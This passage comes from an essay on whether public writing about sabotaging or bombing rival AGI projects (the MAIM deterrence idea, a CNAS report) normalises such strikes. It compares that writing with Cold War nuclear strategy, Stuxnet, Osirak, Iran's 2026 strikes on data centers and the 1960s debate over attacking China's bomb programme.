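Reporters had some excuse, because the recommendation is to test "when and how" the United States might intervene, and the obvious prior question is whether it should. "Might" lets the players decide against intervening, but an exercise that starts from "when and how" could easily make intervention seem like the normal course. Anatol Rapoport would have recognised the problem, since moral judgment is often needed when someone writes the list of options.

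Still, studying an attack is different from recommending one. The same was true in 1958, when officials were furious that somebody had studied surrender. If the public becomes familiar with the idea of bombing Chinese data centers, critics and mocking headline writers will be responsible for much of that, since more people probably saw the headlines than opened the report.

### Two hostile replies

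The South China Morning Post asked William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, about the report. He warned that strikes would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He also called it the height of recklessness to attack data centers "based on how they might or might not be used in the future".

The second objection applies to every preventive strike, but it is especially strong for strikes on AGI projects. An intelligence service that finds a missile can be fairly sure what it is for. But the same data center can train a model to design drugs or to break into computers, and its owner may not know in advance what a model will be able to do. Dir.bg similarly notes that observers can measure nuclear weapons, whereas AGI remains hypothetical.

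Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the report highly inflammatory and said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its more interesting charge is that the report is meant "to keep political space open for the most dangerous option". This is a version of the normalization thesis, in which officials who might have ruled out a strike keep treating it as a possibility, even if no one in Washington wants one now.

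The newspaper also worried that these ideas could "pass through the revolving door into official policy". That worry has some basis, because Kissinger and Schlesinger both took ideas about limited nuclear options into the US government. But Global Times misread its main evidence. Stokes had said that policymakers needed to work backwards from the science to "the policy implications", as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. The editorial treated this as an admission that he was after "policy impact", but he was talking about the technology's consequences for policy, not his own influence.

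A Chinese state newspaper has obvious reasons to make an American think tank sound bloodthirsty, so the editorial is better evidence of who reads such reports than of what they say. Within days of Stokes's online presentation, Chinese readers had a version of his work in which Washington was becoming less reluctant to use force. Carter's advisers seem to have misread Soviet military writing in much the same way.

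This matters because Stokes doubts that China is committed to a race. CNAS describes Beijing's approach to AGI as "messy and still-developing" and says that AGI may never guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. If Chinese leaders are undecided about how important AGI is, they may reason that Americans would hardly discuss going to war over something unimportant. They might then put more money into AGI or move the work to places that are harder to find. Either response would make American officials more nervous.

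Kahn's test was whether silence brings a danger nearer. The result is therefore mixed for AI, in much the same way as for nuclear weapons. The case for open discussion is clearer for accidents than for preventive strikes.

### Making sabotage believable

A deterrent threat works only if the rival believes it, so anyone who wants to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage must want at least some people to find sabotage thinkable. The rival must believe that sabotage is possible, and the threatening government must work out options for carrying it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept and intend this, since they want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge.

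MAIM doesn't require sabotage to become *likely*. If it worked, nobody would sabotage anything, because nobody would make the kind of bid for AI dominance that provokes sabotage. It also doesn't require the public to find attacks on other countries *acceptable* in general. But the four meanings of "thinkable" are hard to keep separate in practice. A threat is more believable if voters would support carrying it out, so a government that relied on MAIM would have some reason to persuade them.

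MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in the order of events. Assured destruction was a threat to retaliate, which nobody had to carry out unless the other side attacked. A MAIM attack has to come before the rival has used its new system against anyone, and preferably before the system works. Waiting for proof would take too long, so officials planning a MAIM attack would be planning to start a conflict on evidence that could be wrong.

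Threatening to strike an AGI project is more like NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first than like assured destruction, because both require a government to make the first terrible move. But NATO's signal to act would have been Soviet tanks crossing a border. A training run gives no signal that clear, so Delaney and the other critics have good reason to ask how a government would know when to strike.

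### Fewer restraints than on nuclear weapons

The prospect of their own destruction has discouraged presidents from using nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo, which took decades to grow, has also discouraged them. Both restraints are weaker for an attack on computers. A government can attack computers secretly or with conventional weapons, and it may expect to kill few people. Stokes writes that cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and Dir.bg reports him as saying that states already treat cyberattacks as more or less normal practice short of war.

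States have acted this way against nuclear programmes. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. Most experts believe the United States and Israel were responsible, and the attack did not lead to war at the time. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The UN Security Council condemned the bombing, but no wider war followed. But some later research suggests that Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme, so the bombing may have sped up the effort it was meant to stop. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so both cases are a poor guide to how China would respond.

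If writing can weaken a restraint, it presumably does so more easily when the restraint is already weak. Nearly everyone shared a revulsion at nuclear war, which made it harder for a book about limited nuclear war to weaken the restraint against it. International law forbids most attacks on other countries and on civilian property, including data centers, but hardly anyone feels a similar revulsion at the idea of bombing one. So writing about strikes may be more likely to affect behaviour than Kahn's writing about nuclear war was, even though a single strike would do far less harm.

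The comparisons these authors use could also affect how readers judge a strike. In the Iran study by Slovic and colleagues, a nuclear strike looked better to people who had just considered a much larger one. An airstrike on a building looks modest beside human extinction, the alternative in Yudkowsky's essay, and beside the nuclear war that gave MAIM its name. Nobody is known to have tested whether the effect extends to strikes on AI projects, but an experimenter could easily do so by changing which danger people read about first.

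Cohn would probably have noticed that the phrase "AI malfunction" leaves out the attacker, since a malfunction is something a machine does by itself, although the abbreviation MAIM restores the violence rather crudely. Stokes is plainer and explains that "kinetic attacks" means "destroying things with missiles and bombs". Cohn wanted that sort of translation, but the word "things" still leaves out the technicians and guards in a data center.

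Philip Green's complaint that strategists claimed false authority applies to some of this writing more than the rest. CNAS calls its report's method "informed speculation" and wants to add some realism to a debate that often becomes fantastical. Green had asked strategists for this kind of modesty. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more confident, particularly when it cites the "relative ease" of sabotage as a reason to think that MAIM already exists. Wildeford doubts that sabotage would be reliable, and neither he nor the paper has a comparable case to cite as evidence.

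Stokes also undermines one reason for a strike, the belief that the first country to build AGI wins everything. CNAS argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the country would still have to apply the technology usefully and affordably. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* says that AGI causes strategic surprise only if its applications are transparent and part of a country's military capabilities. If that is right, a government that sees a rival reach AGI may have time to respond in other ways, and the case for a preventive war is much weaker.

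### The data centers that Iran hit

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These attacks help test the theory that governments get such ideas from strategists. Iran was retaliating against an enemy whose economy and armed forces depend on commercial computing, and nothing suggests that its commanders were trying to prevent AGI. They could have chosen the same targets even if Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Stokes had never written about strikes on AGI projects.

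The first SIOP supports a similar conclusion, because officers planned mass killing before they had adopted any theory of limited war. Armies look for whatever their enemy relies on. As data centers become more important, armies will consider attacking them, as they do power stations and ports.

The Iranian attack is evidence that bombs can interrupt a cloud service. TechRadar cites it as evidence that strikes are fairly effective at disabling AI systems, but preventing AGI is harder, because the researchers and much of their knowledge would survive the loss of a building, and a rich country could replace it.

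The attack may have changed expectations, though. Kahn thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would wear away the belief that using them was exceptional, and the same could be true of bombing data centers. If so, Iran has done more to make such attacks thinkable than any of the three texts. The attack gave officials everywhere an example that did not end in catastrophe. But it took place in the middle of a war, and a peacetime strike on China would break a much more important precedent.

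### No known change in anyone's plans

As of October 2026, no public document shows that any of the three texts has changed a government's plans. That means very little for the CNAS report, which is less than two months old. Governments would also keep such plans secret, as the United States did for decades with the SIOP.

Ideas about such strikes can certainly reach officials. Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI and security, Wang's company worked for the Pentagon, and Stokes advised Joe Biden when Biden was vice president. But officials may not have needed the advice. Sabotaging an enemy's weapons programme is an old idea, and an intelligence service that had worried about Iranian centrifuges would worry about Chinese computers without a think tank's prompting.

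The writing has more clearly changed what policy analysts discuss. In March 2023 a call for airstrikes on data centers struck many people as bizarre. In a December 2025 commentary, CNAS (2025) described a debate that ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to "a nuclear deterrent-like policy of military preemption", and argued that everyone should start from humility. A fringe idea had become one end of an ordinary policy debate in less than three years. But AI also improved enormously in those years, so people would have taken the subject more seriously even without this writing.

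Publication has also brought criticism quickly. Wildeford, Delaney and MIRI's researchers were able to find serious gaps in MAIM because it was public, much as Peierls found the weakness on Kahn's page 92. An arms analyst responded to Stokes's suggestion with a warning within about a week. If officials had first met these ideas in a secret briefing, they might have been told that sabotage was easy without hearing anyone disagree.

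### Two earlier debates about preventive attack

The US government has once before considered attacking China to keep it from acquiring a new technology. In 1963 President Kennedy, alarmed by China's progress towards a nuclear bomb, had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop it, or at least tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents.

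In 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, examined the possible grounds for an attack on China's nuclear facilities. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. That September Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one on 16 October.

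Thinking about a preventive strike in detail therefore seems to have helped officials decide against one. The scenario exercise that Stokes recommends could do the same, especially if the players took seriously his argument that AGI would not bring automatic dominance. But the planners of 1964 worked in secret, so the case is better evidence for careful analysis than for publication. The advisers also left open the option of acting later.

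Iraq is a less comforting example. In January 1998 a group of foreign policy figures published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein, partly because of the weapons he might acquire. Several of the signatories, including Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, held high office when the United States invaded in 2003. The letter probably didn't change their minds, since they already agreed with it when they signed. The attacks of September 2001 also changed American politics before the invasion. Still, they had been arguing for his removal for years before an opportunity came.

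That letter was open advocacy, with none of the detached prose that troubled Kahn's critics. It is closer to Yudkowsky's essay than to the CNAS report, though Yudkowsky wanted a treaty and had no prospect of running the Pentagon. The letter also called for a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons. So far, American leaders have been willing to start that kind of preventive war, but not one against a nuclear power.
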